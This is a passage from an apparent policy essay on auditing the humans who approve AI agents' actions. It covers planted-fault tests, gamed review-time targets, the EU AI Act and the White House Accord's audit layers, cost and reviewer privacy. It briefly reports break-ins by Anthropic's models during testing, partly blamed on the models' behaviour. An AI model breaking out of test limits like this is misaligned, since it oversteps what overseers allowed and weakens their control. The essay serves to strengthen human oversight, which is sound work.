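Testing may also overstate how well reviewers normally do, because people who keep finding faults are likely to look harder. Twenty faults in 500 requests is 4 percent, which is 40 times the rate of an agent that makes faults in 0.1 percent of requests. A tester could spread the 20 faults over 10,000 requests, but one reviewer at the insurance company would need about 40 weeks to review them all. The company could instead give 20 reviewers one fault each. Within two weeks it would learn how well the team does, but very little about any one reviewer.

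### What the law and the White House Accord require

Current demands on AI companies mostly require that human oversight exists. As reported, none requires a company to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, because technical safeguards cannot remove every risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it. A company could claim to meet most of these requirements with a training certificate and a working stop button. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision.

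The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should confirm which date is in force for their kind of system.

In the United States, the main commitment is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

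1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

In December the companies agreed on dates. Each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the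 auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House also announced no means of enforcing the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Duball.

The structure resembles a drug company's, with a quality unit, outside experts and a board that hears from both. It could also cover human review, since an auditor could reasonably treat people's approvals of an agent's actions as a control and plant faults to test whether it works. But nothing in Mascellino's account requires that, and a lenient auditor could conclude that the control was operating as intended because every signature was present, a standard Able's batch approvals would have met.

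Much will depend on who the auditors are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection also applies to the outside experts that drug companies hire.

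Audits of human review also depend on what auditors can access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented this as part of its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. An assessor with that access could choose a day and read its approvals, as an inspector would, while one without it may see only what the company hands over.

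Outside scrutiny has so far concentrated on the models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced plans for METR to review break-ins by its models during testing. Anthropic blamed the break-ins on poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. Desai describes a new service, from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the certifier AIUC, that combines a conventional audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeating the tests every quarter is a sensible guard against decay, and the same visits could also test the people who approve the agents' work.

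The draft Annex 22 for European drug factories goes further than any of these because it includes a clause on monitoring reviewers. If the final version keeps that clause, people who check pictures of glass vials may face more scrutiny than people who approve changes to a bank's software.

### Cost and the temptation to watch the clock

The tests take fairly little time. Suppose ten reviewers at the insurance company each handle 500 requests in two weeks and spend two minutes on each, for a total of about 167 hours. Preparing 20 faults at 20 minutes each takes just under seven hours, and the reviewers spend about the same amount of time reading them, so the test adds roughly 8 percent to the work in the weeks when it runs. Matching approvals to actions is mostly a database query.

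Acting on the results can be expensive. If the reviewers catch two of 20 faults, the company may need more reviewers, fewer requests, or better explanations of what each requested action would do. It may also decide that the review is worthless and end it. It could then use the 167 hours saved to look more closely at the few actions that cannot be undone. A small developer is less able to make such changes, and Desai warns that assessments too expensive for smaller companies would leave gaps.

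Reviewers can easily game a measure of review time. If managers announce that every review must take at least 30 seconds, some reviewers will open the request, answer an email and approve it just after the 30 seconds are up. Total review time goes up, but nobody reads any more than before. An auditor would see this in the log, because honest reviews of postcodes and 900-line scripts would not all take between 30 and 33 seconds. A reviewer who knew this could vary the delay.

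So review time works best as a private clue to which approvals deserve a second look, and makes a poor target. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate friction at important points, and friction works better if reviewers can't get past it just by waiting. Before approving a deletion, for example, the reviewer might have to enter the number of accounts that will disappear. The screen should not display the agent's figure, or she will copy it. Anchoring bias is another reason to withhold the agent's opinion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on this bias, in which people agree with a system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. Tests with planted faults are harder to pass without reading than a review-time target, though reviewers may learn to recognise the faults if the tester keeps using the same kind.

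### Staff privacy

These methods involve watching people at work, in some cases to the second. A manager could use a log of every click to see who is slow after lunch or takes long breaks, and a company that collects the log for safety may be tempted to use it to decide pay and dismissals. Reviewers would then have reason to hide their mistakes, which is the behaviour the records are supposed to expose.

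The company does not need all of that data, but it does need a record of who approved what and when, because nobody can investigate an incident without it. It can keep those entries for years and delete the detailed timings after a few months. It can report planted-fault results for the team as a whole and check door records only when an approval seems impossible. It does not need to film anyone's screen or eyes. Staff should know that tests take place and what managers may do with the results, but not when the tests will happen.

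This has two drawbacks. An investigator who learns of a problem two years later will find the approvals but not how long each took, and team results can hide one person who never reads anything. A reasonable compromise is to let the tester see individual scores and pass on only the very bad ones. Those should lead first to a conversation about workload, because someone who misses 19 faults in 20 may have had 400 requests that day.

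### Another form to sign

The drug industry's habit of blaming failed tests on "laboratory error" suggests that companies can turn any safeguard into paperwork. At an AI company, for example, a manager might test human reviewers by planting the same 20 easy faults every quarter, then file a certificate and show it to the auditor.

This is a good reason to require few records and to prefer those that computers create automatically during the work. A reviewer who must write a paragraph to justify each of 250 approvals a week will soon paste the same paragraph each time or ask an AI to write it.

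Tests whose results can embarrass the company might protect against this, but more documents from reviewers would not. An auditor should ask what the company changed after each test, for example whether it took a permission away from an agent, halved someone's workload or reopened a month of approvals. If a year of tests has led to no changes, either the reviewers are excellent or the faults in the tests are too easy to catch. The tester can find out which by making the next faults harder.
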